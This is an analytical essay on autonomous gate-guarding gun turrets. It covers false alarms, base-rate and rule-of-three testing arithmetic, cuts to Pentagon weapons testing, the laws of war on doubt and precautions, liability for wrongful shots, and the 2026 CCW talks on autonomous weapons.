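Software can reduce false alarms by requiring several seconds of purposeful movement before it raises an alarm, because branches sway in place and rain appears as scattered flashes, while an intruder gets closer. *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) shows 15 hours of radar detections that its method reduced to two alarms, both caused by real people. The paper describes the method as postponing a decision when more information may be coming.

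The box would be a hard test because it moves steadily towards the gate at a crawling person's speed. A rule that flags purposeful movement would probably still treat it as a threat. A wind gauge might help, since cardboard moves with the wind and stops when the gust does, but the turret would at first mistake an intruder crawling downwind for debris. A stricter rule that required a normal walk or crawl would miss anyone who moved strangely, like the Marines who somersaulted past DARPA's robot.

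Waiting also lets an intruder get closer. In one Sandia test, a drone started 400 metres from the site boundary and the alarm came at about 150 metres. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers the remaining 150 metres in seven and a half seconds. At the depot, there are almost two minutes to watch an intruder crawling to the gate from 94 metres away, but somebody sprinting at 6 metres a second would get there in 16 seconds. The Lake Michigan system missed its detection target only for runners, and Russell concluded that it needed a faster sensor.

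### A larger model as a second opinion

A vision-language model could be used to describe the whole picture after each alarm. This could help a great deal in cases like the box, because the model's input would include the heap of packaging outside the recogniser's rectangle. A leading 2026 model would probably recognise a box from a reasonably clear view of the gate.

Current hardware can check a turret's alarms with a model that describes pictures in words. *HaloProbe* (2026), a method for detecting when such models name objects that are not in the picture, uses a small model with 7 billion parameters. These take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, which fits on a cheap computer like those in the Russian drones. The computer must read every parameter from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. At 100 gigabytes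 a second, a ten-token reply from the compressed model takes about a third of a second, plus the time to process the picture. That is too slow to check every object in fast video but easily fast enough for a few alarms a day. The strongest models are much larger and run in data centres, so the depot would depend on a network connection and might wait several seconds for a reply, which is too long for a ship with ten seconds to stop a missile.

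Accuracy is harder to judge. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) uses scenes that contain the things that usually appear with an object but not the object itself, because context can lead a model to report something that is missing. A night-time picture of a fence, with a question about intruders, could similarly lead a model to report an intruder who isn't there.

Suppose the model rejected 99 per cent of the turret's false alarms and 2 per cent of its real ones. In 100 days, two false alarms and 0.97 real ones would remain, so about a third of the alarms would be real, up from one in 203 but still far below the 99.9 per cent the depot might need before firing. A rejection rate of 99 per cent is optimistic, because the model, like the guard, would see harmless objects only if the recogniser had already mistaken them for threats.

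### Limits on place and time

The depot can also keep harmless objects out of the turret's view. If fencing off the strip in front of the gate at night cut their number from 2,000 a day to 200, the same recogniser would raise one false alarm every five days. With the same number of intruders, one alarm in 21 would be real. If the larger model then cut the remaining false alarms by 99 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be real. In practice the two gains would not fully multiply, because the objects that get over a fence in a gale are likely to be light boxes.

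Such limits have drawbacks. Sandia's design needs a 40-metre clear zone round the site, compared with 9 metres for a traditional design, although Sandia estimates that the whole system would be 40 per cent cheaper because it needs fewer fences, lights and trenches. A turret that works only from ten until five can't respond to an attack outside those hours. Staff will also ask for exceptions when a delivery is late, and each exception puts ordinary people back in front of the gun.

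### A warning or a call to the guard

A floodlight and a recorded order to stop would help a lost driver more than any new sensor, because he would probably halt, shout or put his hands up. If 95 per cent of harmless people responded in a way the system could recognise, it would have one-twentieth as many chances to shoot a harmless person. The other 5 per cent might be deaf, drunk, very young or unable to understand the language.

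A warning would not stop the rolling box. If the depot's rules treated continued approach as proof of hostile intent, the warning would make this false positive worse. It would help only if the light also gave a person or a camera a better look at the box. A real attacker would also learn from the warning that the turret had detected him, and would have a few seconds to act.

If the turret calls a guard instead of firing, it raises just as many false alarms, but each one does much less harm. If a wasted walk is a thousandth as bad as missing an intruder, the earlier rule for firing, applied to calling a guard, requires only about a 0.1 per cent probability that an intruder is present. At the depot, that probability is 0.49 per cent for each alarm, so the turret is adequate as a burglar alarm even though it is far too unreliable to fire on its own alarms.

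American nuclear guidance allows a similar burden. According to Sandia's Steven Horowitz, in *Topical Report for DMA* (2026), it recommends no more than one nuisance alarm and one false alarm (an alarm with no identifiable cause) per zone per day. At two alarms a day, the depot would make about 700 wasted checks a year and respond more slowly to a real attack. The guard who goes out to check would face some danger, and he may also stop taking the alarms seriously.

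### Automatic fire only at missiles and drones

The strictest limit on targets lets the gun fire by itself only at incoming objects such as missiles, shells or drones. Mistaking a box for a person then matters little, because the gun may not fire at people by itself. A mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing near the ground strengthens the limit, since nobody can remove it by changing a software setting. The drawback is that the turret no longer stops an intruder on foot unless a person takes over.

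Filtering targets by speed works best against missiles, which fly far faster than any bird or balloon. Small drones are much harder to separate from harmless objects because they can hover, drift or fly at about the speed of a bird. A rule loose enough to include them will also include some birds and balloons, such as the balloon that operators reportedly shot at near El Paso. Even Sandia's combined sensors raised two to four nuisance alarms a day while looking for drones. A gun that fired at every one would shoot at something harmless more than 700 times a year, and its falling bullets could hit people or property.

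Friendly aircraft can still be mistaken for threats under either rule, because some do fly fast and some are drones. The Tornado over Kuwait and the Super Hornets in the Red Sea were approaching people who expected missiles. Working identification equipment, shared flight plans and reserved corridors would help, but corridors restrict friendly pilots, and an enemy who learns the routes can use them.

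## How could a turret be shown safe enough to switch on?

No trial of reasonable length at one gate could show that the turret mistakes fewer than one harmless object in a million for a threat. That would take about three million harmless encounters without an error, or 1,500 days at this depot. But a trial can often expose a bad turret within a weekend. If it is well designed, it can also find the most likely mistakes long before the gate's ordinary traffic would reveal them.

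### From a test score to a year of shots

Suppose the maker reports that the recogniser labelled 99.9 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. The depot wants to know something else, which is how many harmless things the gun will shoot in a year:

wrong shots = harmless objects × share reported as threats × share of false alarms the guard approves

For the depot's current turret and a guard who approves 5 per cent of false alarms, the answer is about 37.

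The test score doesn't give any of the three numbers on the right-hand side. Traffic depends on the gate, and approvals on the guard. The score's 0.1 per cent error can't be used as the middle number because it is measured on single pictures, whereas the turret classifies an object over eight looks and then applies its threat rules. The error also counts people labelled as something else together with harmless things labelled as people.

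The choice of pictures matters even more. If only three of the 10,000 show a cardboard box, a recogniser that mistakes every box for a person can still score 99.97 per cent. At a gate where two boxes blow past each day, it could raise two false alarms a day.

### The rule of three

Even a perfect score on pictures that matched the gate exactly would prove less than most people expect. Suppose the turret misreads each harmless object with probability p, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the p that would make such a clean run happen only 5 per cent of the time:

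(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the *rule of three*:

p = 3 ÷ n

This means that a turret with an error rate above the limit would have made at least one error in more than 95 per cent of such trials, not that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit.

Testing a turret on 10,000 harmless objects without an error therefore gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on its error rate, which would still allow a false alarm every 40 hours at the depot. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million objects without an error, or just over four years at the depot. For 99.9 per cent of the depot's alarms to be real, the error rate would have to be one in 200 million, and showing that would take 600 million objects, or about 820 years.

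The same arithmetic makes it easy to reject the depot's current turret. At one error in 1,000 objects, it would make about four errors in two days on average, and it has less than a 2 per cent chance of making none.

A single error raises the limit. If p is the chance of an error on each object, the chance of at most one error in n objects is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which equals 5 per cent when np is 4.74. One error in three million objects therefore gives a limit of 1.6 in a million, and the trial has to run for more than two extra years to bring the limit back to one in a million.

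| Errors seen | Harmless objects needed for a limit of one in a million | Days at one gate | Days at 100 identical gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1,500 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 2,370 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 3,150 | 31 |

A turret that misreads one object in two million is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through three million encounters without a mistake. After a mistake, the maker will want to correct the fault and carry on counting. This is valid only if the correction changed nothing else, because the earlier encounters tested the old software.

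Treating each object as an independent test is also generous. If most of the 2,000 objects each day are the same lorries and staff as the day before, 1,500 days contain far fewer than three million independent tests.

### A hundred turrets for fifteen days

An army with 100 identical turrets could collect three million encounters in 15 days. But 15 days in June would provide little evidence of how the turrets would perform in a November gale.

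The pooled figure is also an average over the sites. Suppose 99 of them have no loose packaging and their turrets never make a mistake, while the depot's turret misreads one object in 10,000. The average is one in a million, but the depot still gets a false alarm every five days. The depot contributes only 30,000 objects to the trial, and even if its turret misread none of them, that would support a limit of only one in 10,000. Results from the other 99 sites can lower the limit for this gate only if those sites resemble it in the things that cause errors, such as the ground, the light, the camera's height and what the wind blows about.

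Pooling results from different gates is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. Every turret runs the same software, so if one makes a mistake, turrets at other gates might make it too, however different the gates are.

### What a sound trial includes

The depot should begin by writing down where and when the turret may operate, for example in the 100-metre strip, between ten and five, from April to October, when there is no snow. Test results apply only within those limits, so the depot would have to run new tests in January before using the turret in that month.

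Staged trials can then replace much of the waiting. If two boxes blow past the gate on an average day, about 3,000 would pass in 1,500 days. Staff could release the same number in 15 days by releasing 200 a day in a strong wind. If the turret made no errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate for boxes at one in 1,000, or one false alarm about a box every 500 days. This result would apply only to boxes, and only if the staged ones tumble and look like real ones. The depot would have to run similar trials for tarpaulins, foxes and every other harmless thing that somebody has thought of, and volunteers should play lost drivers.

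Some testers should have no script and a reason to win, so that they find problems nobody has thought of. The Marines who beat DARPA's robot with somersaults and a cardboard box were working under these conditions. Such testers show which mistakes are possible, but because they deliberately try to cause them, their success rate can't be used to estimate how often the mistakes would happen at the gate.

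The guard also needs testing, with the screen, workload and night shifts he will have on the job. By the rule of three, refusing 60 recorded false alarms in a row shows only that he approves fewer than 5 per cent of them. To show 0.1 per cent, he would have to refuse 3,000 in a row, which at two a day again takes 1,500 days. Testers could play the recordings faster, but a guard who sees 100 alarms in a shift will probably treat them differently from one who sees two a day. The recordings must include some real intruders, because otherwise a guard who refuses everything would pass.

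During a long field trial, the turret should monitor the real gate and record when it would have fired, with no ammunition in the gun. A software lock is a weaker precaution, because the trial is partly a test of the software. However, the guards will know the gun is empty, so they may approve shots more casually or pay less attention.

The count of harmless objects must start again after each software update. If the maker updates the recogniser every 90 days, each version meets only 180,000 harmless objects at this gate, enough to support an upper limit of one false alarm per 60,000 objects, or one a month. The depot can also test a new version quickly on years of stored video, provided that the developers have not trained the software on it.

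Finally, the depot should write down a condition for switching the turret off before anyone has a reason to dispute it. Suppose it accepts a turret that raises one false alarm every 500 days, and will switch it off if two occur within 30 days. A turret that still works as expected has about a 1 in 600 chance of meeting that condition in a given 30 days. If a change of packaging raised the rate to one false alarm every five days, the chance would be 98 per cent. The condition should count alarms rather than shots, so that the depot can act before the gun hits anyone.

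### What the official guidance requires

The American rules contain most of these elements. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers *operational testing*, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions with its intended users. It requires testers to keep a data set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Testers must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Test plans must specify how often the developers retrain the model and what retesting follows. After fielding, the testers must support monitoring, for example with systems that disengage automatically or return to an earlier version of the software when performance becomes a problem.

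The manual sets no pass mark; each programme's own requirements determine what performance is good enough. It lists accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real threats) and recall (the share of real threats detected) as measures. Precision changes with how common real threats are. The manual also leaves out generative AI until test methods for it mature, which would probably exclude a vision-language model that gave a second opinion by describing each alarm.

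Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 cover *developmental testing*, which engineers do during design. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for tests of calibrated trust, meaning that users rely on the system about as much as its performance justifies. The *DTE of AS Guidebook*, on autonomous systems, recommends adversarial testing, continuous testing and *assurance cases*. An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a stated use. It suits the depot because the maker must state assumptions such as "the other 99 sites resemble this one".

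NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI are much more general. They call for well-defined uses, testing for those uses throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024.

Having such guidance does not ensure that projects follow it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is the part of the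 programme that has to catch whatever the tests missed.

### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. One reason was that the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests, according to an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The test office oversees the armed services' operational tests and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

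In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows the office's authorised civilian posts falling from 89 to 30 in a month, then rising to 45 by January 2026. (Warren's letter and Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) give a starting figure of 126, and it is unclear why the figures differ.) The land warfare group, which would probably oversee a gun turret, fell from 19 posts to 4, then rose to 5.

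The number of programmes the office oversees dropped from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes had finished testing or ended, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Military Times notes that GAO found a risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops this way.

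Equipment bought quickly gets the least oversight. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's accelerated route for new equipment, and its staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid tests.

### The case for fielding sooner

Hegseth defended the change in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept a greater chance that a weapon performs poorly so that troops get it sooner. A unit under daily drone attack has good reason to agree, and the software would go through several versions during a four-year trial. GAO criticises the staff cuts, but its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly.

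How much harm a delay does depends on the place. During a 1,500-day trial with an empty gun, about 15 intruders would come to the depot, and the turret would still alert the guard to nearly all of them, so the delay does little to justify switching the gun on early. At a front-line post with ten intruders a day, 15,000 would come in the same period, and a commander could reasonably refuse to wait. This supports shorter trials where threats are common, and perhaps letting a gun fire at drones long before it may fire at people.

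It also does little to justify having fewer testers. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes an earlier GAO report with 13 recommendations for changing test policy so that weapons arrive sooner. Warren's letter quotes one practice GAO favours, involving testers early, which requires staff. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that the Pentagon's cuts to testing make it harder to be sure that weapons with AI will work as promised.

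Newer policies favour speed even more. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an announcement about counter-drone weapons, which include Bullfrog. Under the policy, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for an unchanged gun mount, but whether it is sensible for recognition software depends largely on whether an update counts as a material change, since an update can alter how the turret labels boxes without altering anything an inspector can see.

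A Pentagon letter of 19 October 2026 on autonomous weapons says that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a realistic test of whether a gun hits drones, but a poor test of false positives, because often nobody can check what the gun hit.

### Which results are public

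The test office's annual reports were the obvious place to look for independent results on American weapons. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed them from the office's public website. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable for some details, since a report that a turret ignores people who somersault would help an intruder. But the removed reports were unclassified, and many had been public for years. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, found that direct links to them still worked on 17 August, and it now hosts copies.

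Those reports may not help a turret buyer, because a gun the military acquires through the accelerated route may never have been on the office's list. Bullfrog's claimed false negative rate is no substitute. Although the developers ran them, Sandia's published trials of perimeter sensors are more useful because they give the number of nuisance alarms, the length of the trial and the kind of site. A turret buyer would also need the season, the software version and the number of harmless objects that passed by.

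## What does the law require in doubt, and who answers for a wrong shot?

In an armed conflict, a soldier who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as a civilian. No treaty sets a numerical threshold, and states disagree about how much doubt rules out a shot. If the depot turret killed a child, the state that switched it on would be the party most likely to be held responsible for the death. A criminal conviction would be much less likely, because most war crimes require intent and nobody at the depot meant to shoot a child.

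### In doubt, a civilian

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states in wars between countries. Its basic rule, *distinction*, is that armed forces may attack fighters and military objectives but never civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An attacker who can't tell whether enemy soldiers are using a school must presume that they are not.

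An army won't be prosecuted under these rules for shooting a cardboard box. But the turret classified the box as a person, so the legal question when it fired was whether that supposed person was a civilian. The label "person" isn't enough to settle this. Somebody crawling towards a depot at two in the morning could be a saboteur, a drunk or a child. The depot's threat rules in effect reverse Article 50(1), because they treat everyone who keeps moving through the strip at night as a target, and the turret can't check whether they are civilians.

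Article 57 also requires *precautions* from those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Switching on the floodlight is plainly feasible at the depot, which has almost two minutes, while a warship with ten seconds to stop a missile can do much less.

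The duty to verify targets falls on people. A guard who approves each shot can verify each target. If the turret fires by itself, the commander who switched it on is the person who decides on the attack, and he has to verify targets before they arrive. He can do this for missiles over open sea, where hardly anything harmless looks like a missile, but it is hard to see how he could do it for people at a gate.

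### Can doubt become a threshold?

One argument for setting a numerical limit on doubt is that soldiers are almost never certain. If any doubt ruled out a shot, Article 50(1) would forbid most fighting, so every army already tolerates some doubt, whether or not it writes down how much. Britain and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia have both treated doubt as a matter of degree. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. In 2003, the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that nobody may attack a person without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant.

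On this view, writing the number down is an improvement because an inspector can check it, unlike the one in a guard's head, which probably changes during a night shift. The commander has to state how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to spare an attacker, and the rule given earlier turns his answer into the required probability that the target is an attacker. If he says 1,000 times worse, that probability is 99.9 per cent.

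The depot's current turret fails any such test, since 202 of its 203 alarms are false. The improved turret mistakes only one harmless object in a million for a threat, but whether it passes depends on where it is used. At the depot, where intruders are rare, 83 per cent of its alarms would be real, so the 99.9 per cent rule would forbid firing. At a front-line post with the same traffic but ten intruders a day, 99.98 per cent would be real, and the rule would allow it. Suppose the same lost driver walks up to each gate and looks exactly the same to each camera. Under the rule, the turret could kill him at the front line but not at the depot, only because other people have been attacking the front-line gate.

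The stronger objection to a numerical threshold is that it doesn't account for what the guard could still find out. If two alarms have the same 99.9 per cent probability, but the guard has two seconds to respond to one and two minutes to respond to the other, Article 57 requires the guard to use the two minutes to find out more. Opponents can also fairly object that the law protects this particular driver, regardless of who else has come that week. That objection is weaker because soldiers also take their surroundings into account, and nobody thinks them wrong to be more suspicious at the front.

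The number also doesn't show how the belief arose. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) describes a soldier who correctly believes that a man is a civilian because he sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping the man. The belief is true but unjustified, since the charity treats fighters too. Devitt suggests that a drone that usually confirms its targets through several channels might have to withdraw if it were left with only its own camera, however high its software's confidence score. She also borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which asks whether someone would still believe a thing if it were false. The depot turret fails this test, because it reported a crawling person when there was only a box.

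The gun must therefore hold fire if the probability is below the 99.9 per cent threshold, but a higher probability shouldn't be enough to permit a shot. Somebody still has to ask whether a feasible check remains and whether the person has put his hands up. This takes time, and the delay may get soldiers killed at a front-line post, which is the point of the British declaration, but it does very little harm at the depot.

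### Legal reviews and the states outside the protocol

Article 36 of the protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. Reviewers can examine a rifle's design once, but their judgement of a turret depends mostly on how often its recogniser is wrong, what it mistakes and where, so they need trial results of the kind the depot would collect. They might approve the turret for use against drones and forbid its use against people. Lawyers disagree about when a software update makes a reviewed weapon count as new and so require another review. The cautious approach would be to repeat the review for every update that changes the recogniser's labels, which could mean about four reviews a year if updates come every 90 days.

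The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. Customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed, still requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions. Whether it also requires them to presume civilian status in cases of doubt is less settled. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains such a presumption. A July 2023 revision came much closer to the protocol, instructing commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The United States has also reviewed the legality of its new weapons since the 1970s under its own policy.

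According to a United Nations transcript of talks in Geneva in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that each state should carry out legal reviews in line with its own obligations, and that agreeing to the text under discussion did not mean accepting it as customary law.

### A gate in peacetime

All of these rules apply only in armed conflict. Most depots are in countries at peace, where human rights law governs a guard's use of force and is much stricter. A soldier at war may shoot an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat, but in peacetime a person's status doesn't justify shooting them. Under the UN's 1990 principles on firearms, police may kill on purpose only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they must normally give a warning first.

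The depot's threat rules never test for a danger to life. They check place, movement and time, which a thief after a heap of spare tyres would satisfy as easily as a bomber. A turret that fired on those rules would break the law even if it never mistook a box for anything. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons made to attack people could spread to police and security work, where their use would probably be incompatible with human rights law. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the laws of war.)

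*Katko v. Briney* (1971) concerned a much simpler automatic gun. The owners of an empty farmhouse had rigged a shotgun to fire when a bedroom door opened, and it shot a burglar in the leg after he broke in to take old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld $30,000 in damages for him, holding that the owners could not use a device to shoot a petty thief when they had no right to shoot him in person.

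A human rights case from Gibraltar deals more directly with doubt. In 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA, believing that they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because those in charge had passed guesses to the soldiers as certainties and made too little allowance for being wrong. A turret presents a guess as a certainty in much the same way when its threshold turns a score of 0.71 into the word "person" on a guard's screen.

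### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what to switch on a weapon that then fires without a person approving each shot.

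Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator may not choose new targets. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's displays and switch it off, and testers must check after software changes that the safety features still work. Designers must make unintended engagements less likely and limit the harm from any that still happen. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development, and a similar group must approve fielding.

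If applied honestly, these requirements would probably stop the depot turret from firing by itself, since even a weekend's trial would probably expose its false alarms. But the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive, and a victim can't sue under it. The Pentagon's research chief told the Senate in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. No replacement seems to have appeared by early November, when *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) still quoted the 2023 wording as the American definition.

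### What the experts agreed in September

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", wording that leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, although the chair had told delegates to stop the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of the 5th.

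The elements, as Lundgren and Wood quote them, describe a lethal autonomous weapon as any system that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results while its human operator does nothing. They think this is far too broad, because debris from a missile that a defensive gun has shot down can also kill someone.

The chair explains in the transcript that a system is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. As under the Pentagon's directive, a system may fall outside the description if people have picked out a particular enemy formation, but not if they have approved only a class of targets, such as anyone who crawls up to the gate tonight. On this reading, a turret at the depot that needs a guard's approval only because of a software setting might also count as autonomous, since it could fire without him. Other states may read the text differently. *Characterizing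 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair lists the other elements. The laws of war and related prohibitions apply to these weapons. People must exercise control and judgment so that the weapons comply with the law. States should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and be able to understand its use and likely effects. The list also includes measures on responsibility.

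The group's deletions matter as much for the box. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethics, and it covers only the laws of war instead of all international law. The ICRC had called it essential to require predictable and reliable target identification, which the depot's recogniser lacks. The narrower scope also leaves out the peacetime gate, even though states had affirmed in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

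### Two more years of talks

The group's work went to the CCW's review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. States gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the experts must also give their advice on the instrument's legal status in 2028, and a binding protocol is one of the options.

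Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for much more, proposing formal negotiations on a binding instrument, with a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower compromise, with the draft due in 2028, and reports that 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. But the CCW works by consensus among 128 states, so one objector can block an agreement. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

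Austria had argued before the conference that another round of discussion would settle nothing, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks. That restriction would exclude a bus carrying troops, which is a military target only while they are aboard and may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon attacks. The ban would cover any weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, so it would outlaw a depot turret that fired at people by itself, however accurate, but allow a Phalanx that fired at missiles. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has similar aims and says that delay puts civilians at risk.

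Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026). The Russian delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. This position has some merit, because distinction and precautions already forbid most of what the depot turret might do, and a ban that ignored accuracy would also exclude a future turret that shot fewer civilians than soldiers do. But Article 50(1) sets no measurable standard for engineers to meet or inspectors to check. A state that wants to keep existing law could still agree to disclose how it tests for compliance, yet the references to predictability and reliability were among those removed.

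Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. Campaigners may try the UN General Assembly instead, where no single state has a veto. A treaty negotiated there would probably not bind the states that make most of these weapons, at least at first, because they could refuse to join.

### If it had been a child

Suppose the country is at war and a nine-year-old girl crawls towards the gate with a cardboard box over her head. The turret labels her a person. The guard sees a cropped image and approves the shot, which kills her.

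A prosecutor would start with the guard. The International Criminal Court can try those who intentionally direct attacks against civilians, and its statute generally requires intent and knowledge. In the Galić case, the Yugoslav tribunal also accepted recklessness, meaning that the attacker knew of the risk and ignored it. A guard who honestly took the girl for an attacker meets neither standard. If he had approved every alarm for a month without looking at the screen, a prosecutor could argue recklessness. National law may also punish negligence, but he could reply that the depot gave him nothing useful to look at. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in his position, who takes the blame for a system he hardly controlled.

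The commander decided more than the guard did, choosing the strip, the hours, the threshold and perhaps the guard's screen. The doctrine of *command responsibility* makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. It fits badly here because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a turret can't commit a crime and the guard probably didn't.

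The prosecutor could instead charge the commander with an offence of his own, and a good report on the gun's trials would help the prosecution. It would give an estimate of about 37 shots a year at harmless targets, including three or four at people if one target in ten is a person. A commander who had read those figures and loaded the gun anyway could hardly call the girl's death unforeseeable. One who had never asked for them might be in a better position in court, which gives commanders a bad incentive not to ask.

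Manufacturers are harder to hold liable. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and an engineer who built a faulty recogniser did not intend to kill anyone. In the United States, a military contractor can usually defeat a claim over a defective design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992 because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat. A manufacturer that hid bad test results would face a greater legal risk, though possibly from its customer rather than a victim's family.

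### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that the machine would sometimes choose the wrong target, or if it learns and acts by itself, because they could then neither predict nor control what it does. An officer orders the machine into battle, but the more autonomous it is, the less his order determines whom it kills. Blaming the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who aren't fully responsible for their choices even though their officers don't fully control what they do.

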